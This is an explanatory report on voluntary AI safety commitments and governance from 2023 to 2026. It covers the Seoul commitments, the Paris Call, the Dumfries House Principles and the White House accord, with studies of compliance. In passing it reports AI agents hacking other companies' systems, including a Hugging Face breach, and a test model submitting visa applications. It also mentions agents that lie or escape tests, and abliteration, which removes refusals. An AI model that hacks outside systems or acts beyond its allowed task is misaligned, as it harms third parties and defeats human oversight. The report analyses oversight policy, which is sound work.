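The summits have also produced a scientific report that governments do not have to sign. The *International AI Safety Report* began as the "State of the Science" report that the United Kingdom announced at Bletchley. Independent researchers write it, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. UK AISI helps run the secretariat. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit, the first full edition before Paris and the second before New Delhi.

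The senior advisers disagree about how dangerous AI is. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned that it could threaten human survival, and Arvind Narayanan, who is sceptical of such warnings. Two others, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, work at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

More than 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations nominate experts to a panel that gives technical feedback on drafts of the report. The writers then decide what to change. Governments have much more control over the reports of the UN's climate panel, whose summaries they approve line by line.

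Because the report is independent, it can discuss matters that a declaration would leave out, such as how little outsiders can verify about a company's safety decisions. According to the 2026 edition, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but the frameworks differ in the risks they cover and in what a company must do when a model reaches a threshold. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, including on whether governments should make such frameworks compulsory.

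The drawback is that governments can ignore the report's findings because they never had to approve them. At Seoul, leaders said they intended to use assessments like the report to guide their policies. But neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration mentions it, even though a new edition had come out shortly before each summit.

### Geneva, June 2027

The fifth summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, an exhibition centre in Geneva, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss government's priorities are to make AI a source of prosperity for everyone and to encourage its trustworthy, responsible and safe use.

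The Swiss government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist who directed the CERN particle physics laboratory from 2016 to 2025, to lead the preparations. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs. It also promises that sponsors will not influence the agenda or the political outcome, which is a useful rule because the companies under discussion may want to sponsor the summit.

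The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is due to host the 2028 summit, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). Tech Policy Press reported that the UAE had also announced it would co-host the 2027 summit, but the Swiss announcements of August 2026 do not mention a co-host.

The Swiss priorities put safety back into the official language of the summits, but they refer to the safe use of AI, not to how companies develop frontier models. The Swiss government says it has left room in the programme for new developments. Before June it will hold a series of meetings called Road to Geneva, where researchers, businesses and civil society groups can argue for a session on frontier risk.

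## What do companies promise in voluntary commitments?

Companies have mostly promised to test their models, protect them from theft and tell the public something about the risks. In the Seoul commitments, they also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a limit, although each company sets its own limit. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which companies and governments signed in November 2026, does not include that promise. The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026 are broader still, and it is unclear whether companies signed them.

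| Text | Convener | Companies | Main promises | Deadline | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | US government | Seven, then eight more in September | Test models before release, invest in cybersecurity, label AI-generated content, share information about risks | None | Companies' own public reports |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | United Kingdom and South Korea | Sixteen, with more joining later | Set risk thresholds; do not develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed them; publish a safety framework | Paris summit of February 2025, for the framework | Published frameworks and explanations |
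| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | France | Nine or ten, depending on the official list | Build shutdown mechanisms, disclose known risks, support outside testing where "appropriate" | None | No checking body; signatories agree to publish non-sensitive test results |
| Dumfries House Principles, 4 December 2026 | King Charles III, with the Ditchley Foundation | Participants include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI | Ten principles, such as prudence at the frontier and human accountability | None | None |

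Where the voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023 mentioned particular models, they covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. This excluded GPT-4 and its rivals. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered much the same issues.

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Indian and foreign developers agreed to share anonymised findings on how people use AI, as evidence for policies on jobs and skills, and to strengthen testing across languages and cultures. Neither promise limits what a company may build. The second still has some bearing on safety, because the Network's joint tests had found that models' safeguards were slightly weaker in most languages than in English.

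### The Seoul commitments in detail

The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024. The first sixteen companies to join came from four regions and, as Longterm Wiki notes, included firms from China and the United Arab Emirates. By 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, the British government had added more organisations to the list.

AGORA summarises the text as three outcomes that companies should achieve: managing the risks of their models, being accountable for doing so and being open about it. The text's introduction repeats most of the White House practices of 2023, including red-teaming and security for unreleased weights. The procedure for severe risks was new.

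A company starts by assessing what its model can do, how people are likely to use or misuse it, and how well its safeguards work. It must do this before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training.

The company then sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". It can define a threshold by what the model can do, by an estimate of the risk, or by other factors such as the safeguards in place. A capability threshold might be the ability to give a biology student substantial help in making a known pathogen. A risk threshold might be a yearly chance of one in 10,000 that the model contributes to an attack killing more than 1,000 people. Testers can investigate capabilities with experiments, but nobody has enough data to estimate that kind of risk with much confidence. For any kind of threshold, it should be possible to assess whether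 a model has crossed it. The company should also explain how it chose the threshold and give specific examples of situations it would consider intolerable.

Next, the company sets out how it will keep risks below its thresholds, for instance by changing the model's behaviour or tightening security around the weights. Under the words "unless adequately mitigated", a model may have a dangerous ability and still be acceptable if its safeguards are good enough. If a company adds a filter that stops 99% of dangerous requests, about 100 out of every 10,000 would still get through. Two companies could disagree about whether that is adequate while both following the text.

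If the risk reaches a threshold anyway, the company follows a process it has described in advance. It may continue only if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", when no safeguard is sufficient, it commits not to develop or deploy the model. The promise about development is harder to apply than the one about deployment, since a company usually has to build a model before it can find out how dangerous it is. By then, someone could steal the weights even if the company stops work.

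In the remaining paragraphs, companies promise to assign staff and money to the work, publish how they carry it out, and share with trusted bodies, such as their home governments, some of the details they cannot make public. They also promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks, so a company that involves no outsiders can keep this promise by saying so.

The text has only one deadline. Each company promised to publish a framework for severe risks by the Paris summit, almost nine months later. Anyone could check this on the company's website. Checking whether a framework is any good is much harder, because a company could publish on time and still set its thresholds so high that no foreseeable model would reach them.

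### The Paris Call and its shutdown mechanisms

President Macron convened the Paris Call at the Élysée Palace on 9 November 2026. Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) that around 50 people joined the discussions, including the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic. The declaration has three parts, which cover common evaluation methods, responsibility, and sharing information about incidents (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026).

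The verbs are a fair guide to how much each party took on. Developers "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They only "acknowledge" the danger of abliteration, a technique for altering a model so that it stops refusing requests. They "recognize the importance" of monitoring emerging capabilities and of protecting researchers who report problems internally. Governments commit to offer whistleblowers confidential channels, but only recognise the need for laws on who is responsible for large-scale damage. On incidents, the signatories recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", which they could do without ever creating one.

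The developers' most concrete promise is to build "fail-safe mechanisms" that can stop any model running "within their control", including models still in training or used only by the developers' own staff. This may add little for a product that runs on a company's own servers, because the company can already cut off its customers. It could be more useful inside the company, where agents may be writing code or running experiments and stopping them in an orderly way takes some preparation. But the clause gives "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns" as examples, so a company could argue that a mechanism that only restricts a model is enough. The clause also doesn't specify when a company must use the mechanism, how fast it must work or who should test it.

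"Within their control" excludes any copy of a model that somebody else has downloaded. Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, which both signed, publish the weights of some of their models. They could not switch off other people's copies, so it would have been dishonest to promise to. The shutdown promise therefore has no effect on the models that are hardest to recall.

### How companies and conveners settle the wording

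King Charles brought AI leaders together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. Beforehand, a royal official told Politico that the King wanted to "convene, engage, listen and encourage debate" and would not offer his own views, according to The Next Web's *King Charles to host Huang and Hassabis at private AI summit*. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts discussions between American and European leaders, drafted the principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that the negotiations took about two months.

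The companies therefore helped to write the principles for their own behaviour. People from government, universities and civil society also took part, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). The talks were confidential, and the announcement does not mention what changes anyone requested. The King acknowledged "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement". Confidentiality probably helped participants speak more frankly, but it also prevents outsiders from finding out whether companies weakened a strict draft or the first draft was already mild.

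It is also unclear what the companies agreed to. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls them signatories, while the Ditchley Foundation calls them participants who contributed to the principles. George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, said the company welcomed the principles, which does not necessarily mean it promised to follow them.

Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists the ten headings, most of which do not name anyone who has to act. One is that AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design", and another is that human accountability "must hold where stakes are ultimate". ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reported a broader requirement, that humans must always be in control because the stakes are ultimate. The heading covers accountability rather than control, and only where stakes are ultimate,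 without specifying which cases those are.

The headings are followed by "practical implications", some of which are more specific. Thesis9, relaying Politico, describes one that would let people appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions about health, justice, education or security. An inspector could easily check whether a hospital offers such an appeal, but the result would reveal little about AI companies' own conduct, because the hospital would normally run the appeal rather than the company that built the model.

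There is a little more evidence of how the Paris Call was drafted, because governments published slightly different versions. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which seems to have gone online first, calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version add "verification". Perhaps Canada posted an earlier draft, though a copying error is also possible. The word appears in a paragraph about what the participants had discussed, and none of the commitments sets up a way to verify that companies are keeping them.

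The official lists of signatories differ as well. Canada named six governments and ten companies, and noted that the declaration was still open to new endorsements. The Dutch list from the next day has nine governments, now including the United Kingdom and Japan, and nine companies, without the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

The Dutch text uses "appropriate" twice, both times in the promise to support outside testing. A single drafter would hardly need the word twice in one sentence, so more than one party seems to have asked for protection there. In the Seoul text, "as appropriate" qualifies four duties: assessing risks before and during training, considering the results of evaluations, consulting home governments about thresholds, and sharing confidential details with them. Three of these can involve outsiders. This evidence is only circumstantial without the drafts, but it suggests that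 companies accept duties to follow their own procedures more readily than duties to let outsiders in.

Companies have legitimate reasons for such wording. A minor update does not need as much testing as a new kind of model, and drafters cannot foresee every case. Governments may also make conflicting demands, as when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to hold new models back from UK AISI. If the two companies had promised every national institute early access without qualification, they would have had to break that promise or defy their own government. Company lawyers also worry that an American company that breaks a specific public promise may face a claim that it deceived consumers.

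A joint text also needs the consent of everyone who signs it, so the most reluctant company has considerable influence over each line unless the convener is willing to go ahead without that company. Google took part in the Dumfries House talks but did not sign the Paris Call. Its decision is consistent with the idea that vaguer texts attract more companies, but the American government's absence from the Paris Call may explain it equally well.

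### What would break a promise on outside testing?

In the Paris Call, developers commit, "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", to help qualified independent evaluators test their models, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Suppose a developer is about to release a model with strong hacking abilities. It might do any of the following:

- It gives a national institute a month with the safeguards off and publishes the results. This clearly keeps the promise.
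- It gives a consultancy that it pays two days with the ordinary product. This probably keeps the promise too, since the clause sets no minimum time or level of access and does not define independence.
- It gives nobody access and explains that the model is much like the last one, so outside testing would be out of proportion to the risk. The company can still claim to have kept the promise, because it judges what is proportionate.
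- It gives nobody access and no explanation. If it has never used outside testers, it can argue that this is consistent with its existing practices.
- Its own safety staff conclude that outside testing is necessary, but executives refuse because they want to meet a launch date. This breaks the promise, though outsiders would learn of it only if somebody leaked the staff's advice.

The clause therefore gives a company little assurance about its rivals, because a rival could skip outside testing and nobody could show that it had broken its commitment.

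A checkable clause would rely on facts instead of the company's judgement. For example, a developer could promise that before releasing any model above its own threshold for cyber attacks, it will give an independent evaluator at least 20 working days to test it with the safeguards removed. On the day of release, the developer would publish the evaluator's name, the dates and the level of access, so that a journalist could check the promise in an afternoon.

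Such a rule would have drawbacks. Twenty days might be far too long for a small update and too short for an unfamiliar system, and a company could escape the duty by raising its threshold. A compromise would let companies skip outside testing if they published their reasons before release. Outsiders could then judge those reasons and check what other companies had done in similar cases.

### Does the Paris Call lack teeth?

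The French AI safety group CeSIA said that the Paris Call lacks teeth, and Stanciuc noted that it contains no shared risk limits. Both are fair descriptions of the text, which sets no penalties or deadlines, even for its central pledge to establish "a structured framework for cooperation". The Seoul commitments at least included a date and a promise to hold back models that were too dangerous.

Macron argued for the declaration on the day of the meeting, saying that AI posed "real risks to our collective security" and that everyone had made commitments on three priorities: better independent and public evaluation, better sharing of warnings after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers. He overstated the result, because developers had agreed to independent evaluation only where appropriate and some participants did not sign. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took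 part in the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not join the declaration.

A better defence is that the Paris Call prepares the way for regulation. Its signatories agree on the need for a clear and predictable regulatory framework and commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. This commitment could add some public pressure to whatever force the law already has, but it requires nothing of companies in countries without such standards.

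Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, had made a similar argument about Seoul. Tech Monitor quoted him in 2024 as saying the voluntary commitment would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures" but was still an important step. According to the Prime Minister of Canada, Bengio's research organisation, LawZero, signed the Paris Call, as did SaferAI, another safety group. Safety advocates were divided over the declaration, and those who signed it may well agree with CeSIA that it is not enough by itself.

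Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a milder version of the same complaint about the Dumfries House Principles. He welcomed them but told the BBC that companies could not keep acting as though they alone decided what happens, according to Thesis9. Demis Hassabis, the founder and chairman of Google DeepMind, valued the principles because they go "beyond regulation" to the values people want to live by, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). He is right that a law cannot settle what people want from AI, but Russell was concerned with who decides, and companies give up none of that control by helping to write principles in private.

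The King called for "more rapid and practical implementation" of the principles. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, suggested starting by making clear who is accountable at each stage of an AI system's life, from design to decommissioning. Nobody has set a date for doing this, whereas the first deadlines under the White House accord fall on 31 December 2026.

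## What does the 2026 White House accord ask of AI companies?

The White House accord asks six companies to put internal controls on their models, give a team the power to enforce them, hire outside auditors and have an independent board committee review progress. The one-page text, which the companies and President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, contains no penalties. It also set no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. It is still unclear who counts as an auditor and how much the public will learn from the audits.

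### Hacking incidents and calls for a slowdown

In the months before the accord, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents, all during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. OpenAI's best-known incident was a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. According to Duball, that breach set off the latest push for safety measures.

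On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face breach. According to Duball's summary, company emails showed executives asking for faster testing, and the testing then went ahead without adequate security checks. If this is right, some OpenAI staff saw the risk but lacked the authority to act on it. The accord's commitment to an empowered internal team addresses that weakness.

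Some company leaders wanted to go further. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, publicly called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk endorsed the call, according to *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 55% of respondents said slowing AI development would be good, and 73% worried that companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

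None of the accord's four commitments would slow AI development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also used the occasion to back a rapid expansion of data centres. Amodei signed the accord, but said after the meeting that ways of dealing with AI's "very real risks" were still under discussion.

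### Who wrote it and who signed

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, came up with the accord, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) and a Politico report that cited five people familiar with the meeting. The idea grew out of a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to Zuckerberg at a state dinner for the Chinese president. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and sent round a draft before the executives' lunch with Trump. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials helped shape the text.

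The dinner took place the week before the lunch, so the accord went from idea to signature in little more than a week at most, compared with about two months for the Dumfries House Principles. This speed helps explain why the accord is so short and why it left dates and definitions for later.

The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, though the White House's December statement lists xAI's parent company, SpaceX, instead. Duball and Londono call the document the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, while *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump told government agencies the same day to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which may account for the second name.

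Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, both attended the lunch. It is unclear why the companies didn't sign, or whether anyone pressed them to. Both had joined the 2023 White House commitments, so a general dislike of voluntary promises is unlikely to be the reason. The accord therefore does not cover two companies that develop their own models and rent out much of the computing power on which other companies' models run.

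### The four commitments

The companies' first promise is to adopt "robust internal controls" that "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models, where alignment means whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The controls are supposed to cover certain "critical areas", but in December the signatories had still not fully defined these, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report based on Semafor's coverage. Until they do, one company could monitor for help with biological weapons while another monitors only for hacking.

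The second commitment is to give an internal team enough power to make sure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This wording clearly responds to the summer's incidents. The word "unintended" is necessary because companies and their customers use models to look for weaknesses in their own systems. But it also makes compliance depend on what the company intended. A model that broke into a stranger's network on a customer's orders might be doing something the customer intended but the developer did not.

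Under the third commitment, each company brings in "independent auditors" to check that its models behave the way their designers meant them to, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Such an audit could catch an agent that lies to its users or escapes from a test. It could also pass a very dangerous model, because a model built to find and exploit software flaws would be working as intended when it did so.

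Finally, an independent committee of the company's board reviews internal progress reports on the controls. Directors can question a chief executive in a way that a safety team cannot, and they can demand changes. But a committee that reads only internal reports depends on managers to report their own failures. It would learn more if the outside auditor reported to it directly.

The accord is more specific than the Seoul commitments about who inside a company should be responsible for safety, but its four commitments do not include the Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risks are too high. A company could release a model without breaking the accord even after an auditor had found it misaligned and the committee had read the finding.

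Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. He said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with bad actors. Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which normally acts against companies that deceive their customers. The omission matters because a deception case is one of the few ways the federal government could punish a company for breaking its promise.

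### The Super Intelligence Force

At the signing, Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools. He then named four officials to lead a federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary; Scott Kupor, who became head of the federal personnel office in 2025; and Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman of the FTC the same year.

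*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. That period ends on 12 February 2027. The members commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". According to a White House account of the meeting, the members did not discuss new laws or rules.

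Clayton runs a working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Cairncross's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to hold new models back from UK AISI. Michael is building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders said they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

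They did not attach a penalty to that warning, but the administration can hurt a company without one. The June export restrictions on Anthropic's models may lead signatories to take the accord more seriously than its wording requires. But such pressure is unpredictable, and the government could apply it over a political quarrel as easily as over a safety failure.

The administration may also be reluctant to punish these companies. MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump, received some of its biggest individual donations of 2025 from people who run AI companies or invest in them. According to election records reported by The Straits Times, Greg Brockman, who represented OpenAI at the lunch, and his wife gave it a combined $25 million.

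CAISI, the government's own centre for testing AI, has no announced role in the accord. The four commitments rely on company staff, auditors and directors, and intelligence and cybersecurity officials lead the working group. CAISI continues to test models under separate agreements with companies. An executive order in June also set up a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Leaving CAISI out seems a missed opportunity, because it has tested these models and could tell auditors what a competent test involves.

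### The deadlines agreed in December

On 3 December the task force's leaders met the companies and agreed dates for the commitments. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, also attended. The White House published the dates on X that evening, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them as follows.

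| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a dated roadmap for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene an independent board committee that will review compliance |

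The accord remained nonbinding after the agreement, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). On 6 December, Stan added that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The last item in the table, on independent committees, is a weaker commitment than the others. In the White House's list, the companies only aim to hold a meeting, so a company whose committee never met could still say that it had tried. IT之家, however, reported that the companies had promised to establish the committees by 31 January.

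The deadlines are also in an awkward order. Each company must hire an auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, so the auditor may have nothing to audit against at first. By the end of January, the committee could be reviewing compliance with standards that are only a few days old, without any results from the auditor. It could confirm that a team, a contract and a document existed but would have little evidence about whether they worked.

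Even so, the dates are an improvement. A journalist can ask each company on 1 January for the name of its auditor and a copy of its roadmap, and a refusal would be informative. Before December, a company that had done nothing could say it was still working on all four commitments.

### The dispute over auditors

An auditor's independence depends on who chooses it, who pays it and who can take away its right to practise. Under the December list, each company hires its own auditor and presumably pays it. The list does not require any outside body to approve the choice. A company could meet the deadline by hiring either a research group that runs its own tests on unreleased models or a consultancy that reads policy documents and interviews managers.

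Avani Desai, the chief executive of the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, sees a "giant loophole" here and asks who audits the AI auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Other industries usually address this through accreditation, in which a separate body checks that auditors are competent and impartial. Schellman already sells accredited AI assurance services, as the article discloses, so a rule that favoured accredited firms would probably bring it business. This commercial interest is a reason to examine the details of any such rule closely, but the loophole exists regardless.

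Accreditation would also raise the question of who runs the accrediting body. YAC News' *The Real AI Threat Isn’t the Machines. It’s Money, Power and Impunity* (2026) alleges that three of the signatories are building the organisation that would certify the auditors. The article is a polemic against the companies, so the claim needs support from a stronger source. If the claim is true, the companies would have influence over the auditors both as their clients and through the organisation that certifies them.

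Financial auditing offers a partial model. Companies listed on American stock exchanges pay their own auditors, but the law makes a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring them, and a public oversight board inspects the audit firms. The accord already provides for a board committee, so AI companies could copy the first safeguard without waiting for Congress, but they could not create a public inspector by themselves.

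Auditing frontier models is difficult for reasons besides money. Financial auditors work from established accounting rules, but nobody has a comparable method for showing that a frontier model will behave as intended. Accreditation can show that an auditor follows its procedures carefully, but not that those procedures would detect a deceptive model. The people best able to detect one often work for AI companies or have recently left them, so using them as auditors raises a problem of independence.

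Auditors' access is just as important. To judge whether an agent might hack outside systems, they would need the model with its safeguards reduced, records of earlier incidents, and versions that only the company's staff use. A company has fair reasons to limit this access, since model weights are valuable and each additional person with access could leak them. It could reduce that risk by having auditors work on its own premises and computers. But the December list sets no minimum level of access, so an auditor might lose the contract to a competitor that asked for less.

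The list does not require anyone to publish the audit results either. A short public statement could name the auditor, describe its access and list any serious problems the company had declined to fix, without explaining how to defeat a safeguard. Without at least this information, an audit may help the company's directors, but rivals and the public will have to rely on the company's claim that it passed.

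### Self-regulation or law

*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president made clear on the day of the signing that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them. Trump argued that models are so complex that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into" them, and he praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had seen. Johnson said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the legislative ideas in an earlier House task force report, and that consensus was "elusive". Londono, writing for the Cato Institute, also supports the accord, with reservations.

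Johnson has a point about speed. Congress was at an impasse, and the companies responded to the summer's incidents within weeks. Zuckerberg described the accord as a start, and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reports that it leaves room for federal legislation later. The realistic alternative in September may have been no agreement. But Trump opposes federal legislation, so the administration cannot treat the impasse as outside its control.

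Trump's argument that models are too complicated for government inspectors is weaker, because it should also apply to the auditors the accord tells companies to hire. CAISI's evaluations suggest that officials can examine these models when companies give them access.

Critics want consequences that do not depend on the companies' consent. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that the only way to reduce the harm was through "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers. Pascal reasons that the public suffers the consequences of the companies' decisions. Chen reports that a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general urged Congress to pass laws on AI safety and transparency without shielding the leading companies from competition. The concern is that large companies will write rules that they can afford to follow and smaller ones cannot.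 The accord does not directly create this problem, since it imposes nothing on companies that did not sign, but it could if Congress later turned its terms into law without adjusting them for company size.

Liability has an advantage over audits and regulation because nobody has to understand a model in advance. A court can look at the damage afterwards and decide who should pay. The group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow have brought a class action against OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face breach. They allege that OpenAI violated the state's computer fraud law, and argue that the agent's autonomy does not excuse the company. The case may show whether existing law covers such incidents. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

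But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and damages could not repair a catastrophe. Liability could also interfere with the accord's audits. A written finding that a model was unsafe would be valuable evidence for a plaintiff, so company lawyers may want auditors to examine less or write less down. The minimum standards due in January, however, could help a court decide what a careful company should have done. A signatory that ignored its own standards would then find it harder to defend itself.

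## Do companies keep their voluntary commitments?

Companies have only partly kept their voluntary commitments. By the end of 2025, twelve of the twenty companies that had joined the Seoul commitments had published a safety framework, as all of them had promised to do. Public documents show that the average signatory of the 2023 White House commitments did about half of what it promised. Outsiders know much less about what happens inside the companies. Four leading developers have since weakened their promises to stop work on models that become too dangerous.

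### Who published a framework

The frameworks were due by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies with frameworks in March 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. The list has no publication dates, so it shows only that at most twelve companies met the February deadline. xAI had only a draft, and published its final version in August, six months late.

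Six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai). IBM had summarised its existing practices but published no framework for severe risks, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices. METR counted the same twelve frameworks in December 2025, and an assessment in July 2026 found that Mistral and Z.ai still had none.

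The companies that have not published a framework promised to do so, though some could argue that their models are no longer at the frontier. A company well behind the leaders could write a short one. Mistral may have a framework that the public cannot see, because it signed the European Union's code of practice, which requires one for the EU's AI Office. A private framework would be better than none, but it would not fulfil the promise Mistral made in Seoul to publish one.

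Publishing a framework was also only part of what the companies had promised. Nine days after the deadline, the Midas Project (2025), which monitors AI companies, judged that most of the sixteen original signatories had not fully kept their promise, including Meta, which had published a framework.

### Scores on the White House commitments

The most direct study of compliance is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It scored all sixteen companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments, including Apple, which joined a year after the first group. The study divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company pays outsiders for reporting flaws. A company got a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes.

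The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and none scored full marks. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits the scores they report for individual companies. Some of the zeros may be unfair, because describing security in detail helps thieves, and because some of the companies build few models of their own. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed something about their security without revealing how to defeat it.

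The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half the companies made no models that produce either, so they had little to do. The eight that did averaged 84%. Joining the American government's consortium was enough to earn a point for belonging to an information-sharing forum, and every company had joined. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because of their testing agreements.

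Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question, and agreed on 76% of them. They settled the rest by discussion with their colleagues, and attributed much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording. Since even people who have studied the text closely can disagree this often, a company accused of breaking a commitment will usually have some defence.

The study cannot show that the commitments changed what companies did, because researchers don't know what the same companies would have done without signing. Every company reported its models' capabilities, for example, but companies like to advertise those anyway. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

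### Grades for the frameworks

A company can publish a safety framework that commits it to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company finds risks, decides which are acceptable and reduces them, and who makes the decisions. Frameworks score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with 0% meaning that the framework does not mention the subject. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

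Of the twelve companies, Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard is drawn from aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. It may be fairer to compare the companies with what their industry has already shown to be possible. A company that adopted the best existing provision among the twelve on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

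Hardly any company had a process for finding kinds of risk it had not already listed. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without a way to measure severity. Seven scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk.

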